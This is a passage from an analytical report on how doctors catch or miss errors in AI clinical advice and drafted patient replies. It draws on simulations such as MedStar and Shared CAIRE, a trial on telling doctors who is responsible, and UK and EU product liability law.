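The adjusted difference was 17 points (95% interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the data are compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it. *A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), the team's abstract from before peer review, had reported the effect as statistically significant. The odds ratio barely changed between the two versions, from 1.94 to 2.08, but its interval was much wider in the final analysis. A hospital should treat the effect as plausible but unproven.

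The last two rows of the table allow another rough check. With suggestions visible, 73 of the 79 correct first diagnoses matched a correct AI suggestion and six did not. With suggestions hidden, 14 correct first diagnoses did not match one. If the AI was wrong in all of these cases, doctors were right in 12% of the cases where it erred when they could see its suggestions, and in 30% when they could not. Cusacovich and colleagues do not report this comparison, and it does not adjust for the doctor or the case, but it points in the same direction.

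Random assignment also did not control which suggestions would be wrong. Doctors who saw the assistant's proposed questions may have asked them, which would have changed the conversation and therefore the suggestions. The 51 wrong suggestions that doctors saw may differ in kind from the 47 they did not see.

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording each doctor's answer before and after showing fixed advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study from 2021, used this method with general practitioners diagnosing skin lesions. After wrong advice from a fictitious AI, their share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points while confidence rose by 5.7 points. The rise in confidence is worrying because a doctor who feels surer has less reason to ask a colleague. Two years later, a much larger study in *JAMA* gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with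 advice from deliberately biased AI models. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and pictures exposing the models' faulty reasoning did not help, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### A reply that is already written

Many American patients write to their doctor through an online portal, and some health systems now use AI to draft the replies. Before adopting such a tool, MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area, tested whether doctors would catch its errors. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe the simulation. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors:

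- a misspelt drug name;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they suggested diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment.

The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor caught all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each erroneous draft unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* also notes that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Only five doctors caught the error in the ketoacidosis case, the fewest for any of the four. That case is probably the source of the 75% miss rate that Ratwani gave in a talk reported in Healthcare Innovation's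 *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The average miss rate across all four errors was lower.

For each faulty draft, at least 65% of doctors missed the error but at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that measures checking by how often doctors edit drafts would count these cases as successes. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some from AI drafts. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected. The doctors who left errors in may have been making similar edits, which a doctor can make conscientiously without checking whether the answer is true.

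A doctor had to think of a diagnosis that the draft did not mention to catch the ketoacidosis error. Omissions like this seem common in real AI text. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions in a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient conversations. In a MedStar test of software that writes up consultations, Biro and Ratwani found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, and omissions were the most common type.

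In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were wrong, which may be close to the real rate if errors of every kind are counted. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran an automated checker over 1,570 real drafts at Stanford, which flagged about 20%. A physician then reviewed 100 of them and found more faulty drafts than the checker had, nearly all with errors in clinical reasoning. Drafts that would endanger a patient must be much rarer, and the prevalence effect gives some reason to expect doctors to miss a larger share of them.

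Because the simulation had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, we can't tell how many would have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug without an AI draft. The hidden suggestions in Madrid addressed this same problem of coincidence. The misspelt drug name is an exception, since a doctor writing from scratch would hardly make the same typo. The simulation may also exaggerate how many drafts go out untouched. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used.

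The doctors themselves were content. Nineteen of the 20 called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought them safe to use.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

A doctor who misses one bad suggestion might still learn from patients' outcomes that the software is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were practising doctors.

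Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

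| | Drug works equally for both groups | Drug works for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 70 | 68 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels, and their ratings hardly changed when the drug stopped working. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among the general public.

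Part of the explanation is that the doctors' own choices distorted what they saw. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. With a drug that worked equally well for everyone, this would lead to about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, so a doctor who compared only those totals would conclude that the AI had been right. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but the average doctor left only three "high sensitivity" patients untreated. The mistake also harmed the "low sensitivity" group, which received ten fewer doses per doctor and so had about five fewer recoveries.

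The doctors arguably behaved reasonably, since they knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and had no reason to suspect the classification. Vinas and colleagues accept that the experiments cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference, but argue that the doctors' ratings should at least have reflected the recoveries they had watched. The second experiment supports this argument, because a doctor who followed the classification when deciding whom to treat could still have noticed that untreated patients did just as well.

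The experiments do not show that the AI's involvement mattered. Every patient had a label that supposedly came from an AI, so the doctors might have followed a label from a human expert just as readily. Doctors who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than others did.

A hospital cannot rely on individual doctors to notice that a classifier is worthless, even if they get immediate feedback on every patient. Real feedback is slower, and much of it never reaches the doctor who made the decision. To detect the problem, someone would have to collect outcomes across many doctors and compare treated and untreated patients who were given the same label. That comparison could still mislead if doctors leave only unusual patients untreated.

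### What lets an error through

The contrast with the Imperial result suggests that plausible errors get past doctors more easily than glaring ones. A stomach bug is a reasonable first diagnosis for a sick child, while a maximum dose of vasopressor is clearly wrong for a patient with high blood pressure. But plausibility cannot be the whole explanation, because at least 13 of the 20 MedStar doctors also let through a misspelt drug name that was visible on the page.

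Giving doctors a ready-made text may matter as much. The doctors in Madrid had to enter a diagnosis and the doctors at Imperial had to prescribe a dose, so they could not finish without forming a view. A doctor given a draft reply can complete the task just by pressing "send". Prompts that appear when the doctor's answer differs from the software's would not help much here, because the doctor never records an answer to compare. Asking doctors to note the likely diagnosis and its urgency before opening the draft might help, although it would take up some of the time the draft is meant to save.

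Time pressure probably affects whether doctors catch AI errors, but the evidence is weak. The MedStar team names overwork as a possible reason for the missed errors, but none of the three studies compared rushed doctors with unhurried ones. In Madrid, the assistant's benefit looked smaller when doctors had seen more patients in the previous two hours, but chance could explain this (P = .08), and the analysis covered overall accuracy, not how often doctors adopted wrong suggestions. Consultations with the assistant also took 11% longer.

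Experience probably helps doctors resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% of images correctly after wrong advice, less than half the share for very experienced radiologists. The Madrid doctors had a median of six years' experience, so a more experienced group might have resisted the assistant's errors better.

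These results don't support a firm ranking of errors or tools. A miss at MedStar meant that the doctor sent a message with the error still in it, while a match in Madrid meant that the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with the AI's, even if the second was correct. The accounts of the MedStar simulation also leave out how often doctors spoiled one of the 14 sound drafts, so we can't tell from them whether the doctors were bad at telling good drafts from bad or simply reluctant to change anything. MedStar tested only one error of each kind, and the most-missed error got past at most two more doctors out of 20 than the least-missed one. That difference is far too small to show that omissions are more dangerous than typos.

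A fairer comparison would show the same error, such as the missed ketoacidosis, to some doctors as a finished reply and to others as one item in a list of diagnoses. A third group would answer the same message without AI. Half of each group would work under time pressure.

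## Shared CAIRE: simulated consultations reviewed by other clinicians

If a doctor in England misses an AI error and it harms a patient, a court will ask whether other competent doctors would have acted the same way. The Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project used simulation to try to answer this question. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a white paper by Lawton and colleagues, describes how 21 NHS clinicians saw patients played by actors, with the help of a simulated AI ("Wizard of Oz") tool. A separate group of clinicians then read the transcripts and judged the consultations.

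The white paper concludes that, for now, AI should give clinicians information but no treatment recommendations. The MPS Foundation funded the project. The foundation's parent organisation, Medical Protection, defends clinicians against claims, so it has an interest in developers carrying more of the liability.

### Six models and six patients

The clinicians ranged from trainees with two years in their specialty to consultants. Each spent two hours on three cases in diabetes or obstetrics, with a different model of AI support for each case.

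| Model | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing | Holds an ordinary consultation |
| 2. Recommendation only | Recommends a treatment, based on the electronic record | Talks to the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
| 3. Information only | Highlights useful facts from the record, such as risk figures | Holds an ordinary consultation |
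| 4. Recommendation with information | Does both | Holds an ordinary consultation |
| 5. Sign-off | Talks to the patient and agrees a decision with them | Signs the decision off, or rejects it and arranges a consultation |
| 6. Chat first | Talks to the patient, then gives the clinician the conversation and a recommendation | Talks to the patient and reaches a decision |

The recommendation-only model is the one that Lawton and colleagues consider most common in healthcare today.

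The clinician had to decide whether to start insulin in the diabetes cases and whether to advise a caesarean section in the obstetric cases. In each specialty, the software's recommendation was sound in one case and flawed in the other two.

| Recommendation | Diabetes case | Obstetric case |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with clinical guidance | A lorry driver | A social media influencer |
| Contradicts clinical guidance | A pregnant woman with abnormal blood sugar | A woman whose previous baby came at 26 weeks |
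| Oversimplifies an ambiguous case and gives only one option | A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | A woman with a traumatic previous birth |

The 21 clinicians had three cases each, which makes 63 consultations across 36 combinations of six models and six patients, or fewer than two per combination on average. The study can reveal problems that a hospital might not have thought of, but it cannot separate the effect of a model from the effect of a case, or from the habits of the one or two clinicians who were given that combination.

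### A wrong recommendation, from script to review

The AI recommended a vaginal birth for the woman whose previous baby was born at 26 weeks, although she has a vertical scar from that delivery. Guidance advises against vaginal birth with this kind of scar on the womb because it can tear during labour.

Independent clinicians checked the case for accuracy. Five members of a patient panel then suggested what such a patient might think, feel and ask, and the researchers used their suggestions to brief the actor. The researchers also built a mock electronic record that resembled those already in use, with the patient's history, earlier notes and medication. A button in the record brought up the AI's output.

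An obstetric clinician, identified in the white paper as C01, saw this patient using the recommendation-only model, which gave no reasons for its advice. In an interview afterwards, C01 described a lot of second-guessing and wondering, "am I barking up the wrong tree?" She also imagined a panel of experts reviewing the case, seeing the scar in the notes, concluding that the output had led her to the wrong decision, and holding her at fault.

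C07 saw the same patient, but was given information alongside the AI's recommendation. C07 disagreed with the AI and did not tell the patient what it had suggested, because the suggestion went against C07's clinical judgement.

The actor filled in a short survey after each consultation, and the researchers transcribed the recording. Each outside reviewer then received three transcripts chosen at random. Reviewers used a questionnaire to rate each consultation from 1 to 5 and to say whether they agreed with the outcome, whether colleagues would agree, and who would be responsible if the patient came to harm.

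Lawton and colleagues do not report what C01 finally advised, how many clinicians followed the two recommendations that contradicted guidance, or what the reviewers thought of those consultations. Shared CAIRE therefore has no stop rate, though its design could have produced one, and its evidence about wrong advice consists of what clinicians said about that advice.

### Bolam, Bolitho and the 73%

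The reviewers stood in for the "responsible body of medical opinion" in the Bolam test. The test comes from a 1957 case about a patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant, and the profession disagreed about whether they should have. Under the test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would accept the doctor's actions as proper, even if other doctors would not.

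In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords limited this protection. The supporting opinion must have a logical basis, meaning the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. A judge can reject expert opinion without this basis, though the Lords expected that to be rare.

The University of York's *Doctor Says No* explains that asking whether a body of doctors would find the AI-supported decisions reasonable may help determine what each model means for liability. The reviewers agreed with the outcome in 73% of reviews, or about 59 of 81 if everyone answered. They thought colleagues would agree in 81% of reviews.

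The second figure is closer to the Bolam test. A reviewer who would have chosen differently may still accept that other responsible doctors would have made the same decision as the clinician, and the eight-point gap suggests that some reviewers did. Neither percentage settles whether a decision met the test, because the test doesn't depend on how many doctors agree. A minority of doctors can be a responsible body, so a decision that only a third of reviewers supported might be defensible. Under Bolitho, the decision must also have a logical basis. Even if every reviewer had excused C01 for following the AI, a judge could still ask why it was logical to follow a recommendation that conflicted with the scar recorded in the notes.

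Court experts see the full records, write reasoned reports and may face cross-examination, while the reviewers had a transcript and a questionnaire.

Even as a measure of opinion, the 73% is hard to interpret. The 95% confidence interval would be about 62% to 81% if the 81 reviews were independent, but it should be wider because each reviewer judged three consultations and some consultations had more than one reviewer. The figure also combines good and bad recommendations across all six models. Doctors disagree about treatment even without AI, so the natural comparison is with the model that had no AI, but only about five reviews (6%) covered that model. The white paper does not report the rate of agreement for any individual model, so the review stage does not show which model is legally safest for a clinician.

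The insulin and caesarean cases also involve advice about risks and alternatives, which *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) governs instead of Bolam. In Montgomery, an obstetrician had not warned a woman with diabetes of a serious risk of vaginal birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. A panel of doctors cannot decide for the patient whether a risk is material.

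### Who expected to be held responsible

All 21 clinicians expected to be liable if a patient was harmed after a consultation with AI. C07 could think of one exception, in which the AI read the notes, made the decision and dealt with the patient without a clinician's involvement. This certainty contrasts with an Alan Turing Institute survey, cited by Lawton and colleagues, in which only 30% of clinicians said they clearly understood who was responsible for a wrong decision made with AI. The two results are compatible, since a clinician can be sure of being blamed without knowing the law. According to the white paper, the 21 clinicians' expectation is correct under current law.

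The sign-off model comes closest to C07's exception, but every clinician who had it chose to call the patient in. There were probably about ten of them, because 53 of the 63 consultations had an actor and the sign-off model did not use one. With a sample that small, the true share of clinicians who would sign off without seeing the patient could still be as high as 31%. Calling the patient in also took these clinicians no time, because the extra consultation never took place and no other patients were waiting. On a busy day, more of them might sign off without seeing the patient. If they did not, the model would save little time, because each patient would talk first to the software and then to the clinician.

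Signing without real scrutiny also affects organisations' duties under data protection law, which requires them to tell people about decisions based solely on automated processing. Lawton and colleagues cite guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that a decision still counts as solely automated if the clinician rubber-stamps it.

For every model, most actors held the clinician responsible when asked after the consultation (60% to 91%), and only a minority named the patient or the AI. However, clinicians had told the actors about the AI in only 12 of the 53 consultations, and a real patient who doesn't know about the software cannot ask the hospital to account for it. Most actors said they did not mind the omission, though one wondered what else the clinician had left out.

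The reviewers held the clinician responsible for any harm in 45% of their answers (30 of 67). Another 27% (18 answers) fell under "other". In these, reviewers said it depended on the type of harm (seven answers), named the hospital trust (four), wanted an investigation first (four), said it depended on the situation (two) or were unsure (one). No reviewer named the developer in these answers.

The answer categories may explain part of this. The published categories are clinician, patient, patient and clinician, no one, and other, so a reviewer who blamed the hospital or the developer had to write it in. The question was also about "responsibility" and did not separate accountability from liability. If the answers were independent, the interval around the 45% would run from 33% to 57%. The result fits the liability sink argument, but it would be equally fair to say that less than half of the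 reviewers' answers put responsibility on the clinician alone.

Several of the white paper's numbers do not agree with one another.

| Published figure | Problem | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|
| 28 reviewers in the methods, 27 in the results | 81 reviews at three each require 27 | 27 |
| Clinicians disclosed the AI in 80% of diabetes and 72% of obstetric consultations | The counts behind these rates (28 of 35 and 13 of 18) add up to the 41 consultations without disclosure | Disclosure in 20% and 28% |
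| The text gives 45% for "clinician", but the chart does not show this value | The chart's five values add up to only 82%. Replacing its 28% with 45% brings them to 99%, and the counts fit 67 exactly | 45% |
| Only 10% of consultations fell below expectations | No two of the five grades in the chart add up to less than 14% | At least 14% |
| 41 of the 18 "other" answers called for an investigation | The remaining categories leave room for four | 4 |
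| 13 actors, of whom five were men and seven women | These add up to 12 | Unclear |

The disclosure error reversed the published comparison, and obstetric clinicians in fact told patients about the AI more often. But the corrected rates rest on seven and five consultations, far too few to show a difference between specialties. The 53 consultations appear to include those without AI, where there was nothing to disclose, so the true disclosure rate was probably somewhat higher than 12 in 53.

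### Pressure to defer

Lawton and colleagues use the term "algorithmic deference" for following an AI recommendation despite thinking it suboptimal. A clinician might do this because, for example, rejecting the recommendation would be hard to justify in court. This differs from automation bias, which is trusting the software too much, because a clinician who defers may not trust it at all.

Several clinicians described this kind of pressure. D06, who saw the pregnant woman with abnormal blood sugar, disagreed with the AI and felt uncomfortable because they suspected they had missed something. D04 felt slightly pressured to start insulin for the lorry driver and would probably have continued with lifestyle changes without the AI. D10 disagreed with the AI about the same patient and lost confidence for the rest of the consultation.

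In the lorry driver's case, though, the AI agreed with clinical guidance. D04 felt pressure towards the treatment that the guidance recommended, and D10 was perhaps right to feel less confident. The white paper presents both accounts as evidence of a problem with AI recommendations, but they could equally describe software correcting a doctor. Clinicians felt discomfort whether the advice was right or wrong, so discomfort is a poor guide to whether they should reject it.

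The interviews also can't establish that any clinician deferred in the strict sense, which means following advice they privately judged to be worse. The Imperial simulation recorded a decision before and after the AI's advice appeared. Doing the same in Shared CAIRE, and asking the reason for any change, would have distinguished deference from persuasion.

In the Alan Turing Institute's survey of 929 doctors, 54% felt confident about ignoring AI recommendations they disagreed with, as did 58% of those already using AI. Clinicians who faced such a disagreement in the simulation, with a patient in front of them, sounded much less comfortable, which a survey would probably miss.

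### Should AI inform or recommend?

The argument for information-only tools builds on the liability sink. Rejecting a recommendation does not protect the clinician either, because if the patient then comes to harm, the claimant's lawyer can ask why the clinician rejected it. Fear of that question gives clinicians a reason to accept advice they think is worse for the patient, and experiments with mock jurors lend the fear some support. Lawton and colleagues therefore advise that, until product liability law changes, healthcare organisations use only tools that present information. They add that clinicians generally preferred the information-only model, which gave them risk figures that they could not remember themselves and could show to the patient.

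This policy deprives clinicians of good recommendations, which can make diagnoses more accurate, as the Madrid consultations suggested. If a tool's recommendations are usually right, hiding them to protect the clinician may harm patients. The legal benefit to clinicians could also shrink. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group, issued a statement on liability for AI under English law. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, a professional could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

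Information can also steer a decision. A tool that displays the risk of a torn scar but leaves out the risks of repeat surgery favours one answer without recommending it. D08 felt like "a vessel" who passed on the facts and options on the screen, and one of the two consultations this remark referred to used the information-only model. D11 was surprised by a recommendation and felt guilty about disagreeing with it. The white paper also labels this consultation information-only, so either the label is wrong or D11 read a recommendation into the information. In Pulse Today, a Dr Painter warned that AI whose workings clinicians can understand might itself lead to automation bias, leaving them to "hold the can" when a decision goes wrong.

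A diagnostic tool does not solve the courtroom problem either. Suppose the screen shows a high risk of a torn scar, the clinician advises a vaginal birth and the scar tears. A lawyer can ask why she ignored the figure, just as he could have asked why she ignored a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues partly recognise how little separates the two kinds of tool. They warn hospitals not to link a diagnostic tool to a protocol that dictates treatment, since this would in practice turn it into a recommendation system.

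The largest gap in the evidence is that the researchers describe errors only in the recommendations. Clinicians with the information-only model apparently never saw a wrong risk figure, and C07 remarked that the numbers looked familiar. The study therefore compared recommendations that were sometimes wrong with correct information, so it's unsurprising that clinicians preferred the information. Their preference is also weak evidence of safety, since the MedStar doctors liked the AI drafts too. A fairer test would put the same mistake, such as overlooking the scar, into both models and compare how many clinicians caught it.

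The case for having the software give only information, without recommendations, is strongest when the right treatment depends on what the patient values, or when nobody has shown that the recommendations are reliable. It is much weaker for narrow questions that the software has a good record of answering, such as whether a drug dose is ten times too high.

### Product liability in December 2026

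The white paper's advice applies until the law changes, and the law is changing at different speeds in Great Britain and the EU.

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim compensation for injury from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) notes that the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". According to Burges Salmon, the July statement says that pure software is unlikely to count as goods, but that the Act does apply to AI built into a physical product. A dosing algorithm might therefore be covered in an insulin pump but not on a hospital computer. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, reads the statement as saying that medical professionals who use a scanner with built-in AI probably still owe the patient a duty of care.

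The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, called the Act "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). Its consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability* page. The government will then decide whether to legislate, so the Act still applies in December 2026.

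The Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them. It also proposes a rule for cases where a defect is exceptionally difficult to prove. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* explains that the defendant would have to choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, and taking on the burden of proving that the product was not defective. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a patient has little chance of finding out why a model produced a particular recommendation.

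The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including cloud services, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, if a company fails to do so, presume that its product is defective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

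The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 ("on or after" that date, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Older products stay under the previous rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new ones. For some years, a hospital may therefore use two similar tools that fall under different liability rules.

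Member states must also write the directive into national law, and until they do, patients generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Only Hungary had done so by June 2026, according to Jones Day, and Ireland had not published draft legislation by 4 December, according to Matheson. The directive does not apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland must implement it, so patients there may gain a claim against software developers that patients in Great Britain lack.

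Suppose C01 followed the AI, the scar tore and the patient sued. Under the current British rules, her easiest claim would be against C01 for negligence, since the scar was in the notes. Under the new EU rules, she could also sue the developer, but she would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, unless a presumption helped her. The developer would probably reply that one wrong recommendation doesn't make a product defective, and that the obstetrician could see the scar. C01 might end up sharing the liability. Lawton and colleagues want liability to be shared and do not ask for clinicians to be exempt.

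Product liability reform would not help a clinician who rejects good advice from an AI. If the AI correctly recommends a caesarean, C01 advises against it and the patient comes to harm, the software has no defect and the developer owes nothing. The fear of having to explain that rejection in court is central to the argument against recommendations, and reform would not reduce it. To reduce that fear, hospitals and regulators would need to issue guidance, which Lawton and colleagues also call for, telling clinicians that nobody expects them to defer to an AI they disagree with.

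A hospital that wants recommendations sooner can use its contract with the vendor to protect clinicians. Lawton and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider buying such tools only if product liability covers the harm or the vendor agrees to share or cover the losses when a clinician is held liable for following bad advice. That agreement protects clinicians only as far as the vendor can pay, and they can lose more than money. When asked about trusting the software's output, D02 was thinking of registration with the General Medical Council, which doctors need to practise in the UK.

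## A randomised experiment on telling doctors who is responsible

All 21 clinicians in Shared CAIRE expected to be liable for harm, but the project could not show whether that belief changes how well a doctor uses AI advice. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this with 96 hospital doctors in China in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They told some doctors that they alone were responsible, told others something different, and compared their diagnoses. The doctors diagnosed ten written cases online, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

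Liu and Wu studied responsibility diffusion, the weakening of a person's sense of responsibility when others share it. Social psychologists use the idea to explain why people are less likely to help a stranger when other bystanders are present. A doctor who thinks the AI's developers share responsibility might likewise check its advice less carefully.

Doctors were most accurate in the group that received a cue about their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI. But the cue also told them to check the case again, and they had information about the AI that the other groups lacked, so it is doubtful that the message about responsibility made them more accurate.

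### One case in four versions

A computer assigned the doctors at random, and each group ended up with 24. The cases came from the question bank of China's national medical licensing examination, and two clinical experts rated five as easy and five as difficult.

| Group | Message to the doctors |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility |
| Full responsibility | The doctor alone is responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI is involved |
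| Equal responsibility | The doctor and the AI system share responsibility equally |
| Dynamic responsibility | Where your diagnosis differs from the AI's, verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision |

These summaries follow the trial's protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. The published article says the messages divided responsibility between doctors and the AI's developers, not the AI itself. This matters for the equal group because software, unlike a developer, cannot be accountable or liable, so a doctor told she shares responsibility with it could reasonably conclude that she still has all of it.

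In an invented example of the procedure, a 60-year-old man has sudden chest pain that spreads to his back. The doctor diagnoses a heart attack and rates her confidence at 5 out of 7. She then sees GPT-5.2's suggested diagnosis, a tear in the aorta (the body's main artery), with reasons. She records whether she agrees with the advice and whether the two diagnoses match. If they matched, she would go straight to the next case. Because they differ, the platform gives her the option to revise hers. Before she submits her answer, she sees the message for her group (the control group sees none). She changes her diagnosis to a torn aorta and rates her confidence at 6. Her answer counts as correct if it matches the reference diagnosis.

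The session lasted about ten minutes, according to the trial's public register entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors* (2026). The doctors had less than a minute per case, so an instruction to check again may have affected them more than it would affect doctors with more time.

### Thirty more correct diagnoses

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Difference from control, in points (95% interval) | P |
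|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | .93 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | .07 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | .004 |

P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the messages had no effect. Each group submitted 240 final diagnoses. Compared with the control group, the full-responsibility group got one more diagnosis right, the equal group got 23 fewer right and the dynamic group got 30 more right.

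Chance is unlikely to explain the dynamic group's result. Liu and Wu made twelve comparisons between pairs of groups, six for accuracy and six for confidence, and the result's P value stays just below .05 even when multiplied by twelve to account for them. The size of the benefit is much less certain. With 24 doctors per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, and small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. There were also only ten cases, each of which could add at most 24 correct answers to a group's total, so two unusual cases could in principle account for all 30 extra correct answers.

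The interval for the full-responsibility result runs from a loss of nine points to a gain of ten, so the result does not rule out an effect of telling doctors they are responsible. There is also reason to expect little difference, because doctors in the control group probably assumed they were responsible anyway. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents held the clinician solely responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and another 48% gave the clinician some of the responsibility.

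Liu and Wu overstate this result when they say it contradicts the "captain of the ship" doctrine, under which the doctor in charge is responsible for whatever happens under their command. A rule about who compensates a patient may be fair or unfair whether or not it makes doctors better at diagnosis.

### Does the calibration figure add up?

The second main outcome was confidence calibration, meaning how closely doctors' confidence matches how often they are right. Liu and Wu say they converted each confidence rating from the 1–7 scale to a 0–1 scale, scored the diagnosis as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and took the absolute difference, so a lower score means better calibration. The doctor in the invented case rated her confidence 6, which becomes 0.83. Her score is 0.17 if she is right and 0.83 if she is wrong.

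The average gap was 0.150 in the control group. It was 0.193 with full responsibility (difference from control 0.043, 95% interval −0.038 to 0.124, P = .29), 0.383 with equal responsibility (difference 0.233, 0.139 to 0.326, P < .001) and 0.040 in the dynamic group (difference −0.110, −0.179 to −0.040, P = .003).

This last average is hard to believe if the researchers calculated it as described. The dynamic group got 68 of its 240 final diagnoses wrong. Even if its doctors gave every correct diagnosis the maximum rating, which would add nothing to the gap, they could only reach an average of 0.040 by rating their wrong diagnoses below 2 out of 7 on average, although they had just chosen to submit them. A doctor with the same accuracy who always gave the maximum rating would have an average gap of 0.28.

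More probably, the researchers subtracted each doctor's share of correct answers from their average confidence over the ten cases and kept the sign, so overconfident and underconfident doctors would partly cancel out. The standard deviation (SD) of 0.084 fits this better because it is twice the average gap, which would rarely happen if gaps could not fall below zero. Only the raw data could confirm this, but if it is right, adding the gap to the accuracy gives each group's average confidence.

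| Group | Share correct | Average gap | Implied confidence (0–1) | Implied rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 | 0.742 | 5.5 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 | 0.789 | 5.7 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 | 0.879 | 6.3 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.757 | 5.5 |

On this reading, the dynamic group was about as confident as the control group, and its calibration improved because more of its answers were right. The calibration result would mostly repeat the accuracy result. It would not mean that doctors knew which of their answers were wrong, because a doctor who is 70% confident in every diagnosis and gets seven out of ten right has no gap between confidence and accuracy. The equal group would be the worrying one, with the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence.

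There is a smaller discrepancy in the control group's SD for calibration, which is 0.145 in the article's table but 0.105 in the abstract. The published interval fits 0.145. The dynamic group's accuracy has an SD of 0.105, so someone probably copied that number by mistake.

### Responsibility or a prompt to think again?

Liu and Wu write that the groups differed only in how the messages allocated responsibility, but according to their own protocol, the dynamic group also saw the AI's confidence level. The instruction to verify the information doesn't allocate responsibility either. Liu and Wu don't mention the confidence display in the text of the article, and they paraphrase the prompts without quoting them.

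Doctors could change a diagnosis only if it differed from the AI's. At that point, the dynamic and full-responsibility groups had much the same message about responsibility, that the decision was theirs, yet the dynamic group was 12 points more accurate (P = .003). Liu and Wu attribute its success to the timing of the cue, at the moment of disagreement. But they also report that every experimental group saw its message during each case, so the instruction to verify and the AI's confidence level are likelier explanations.

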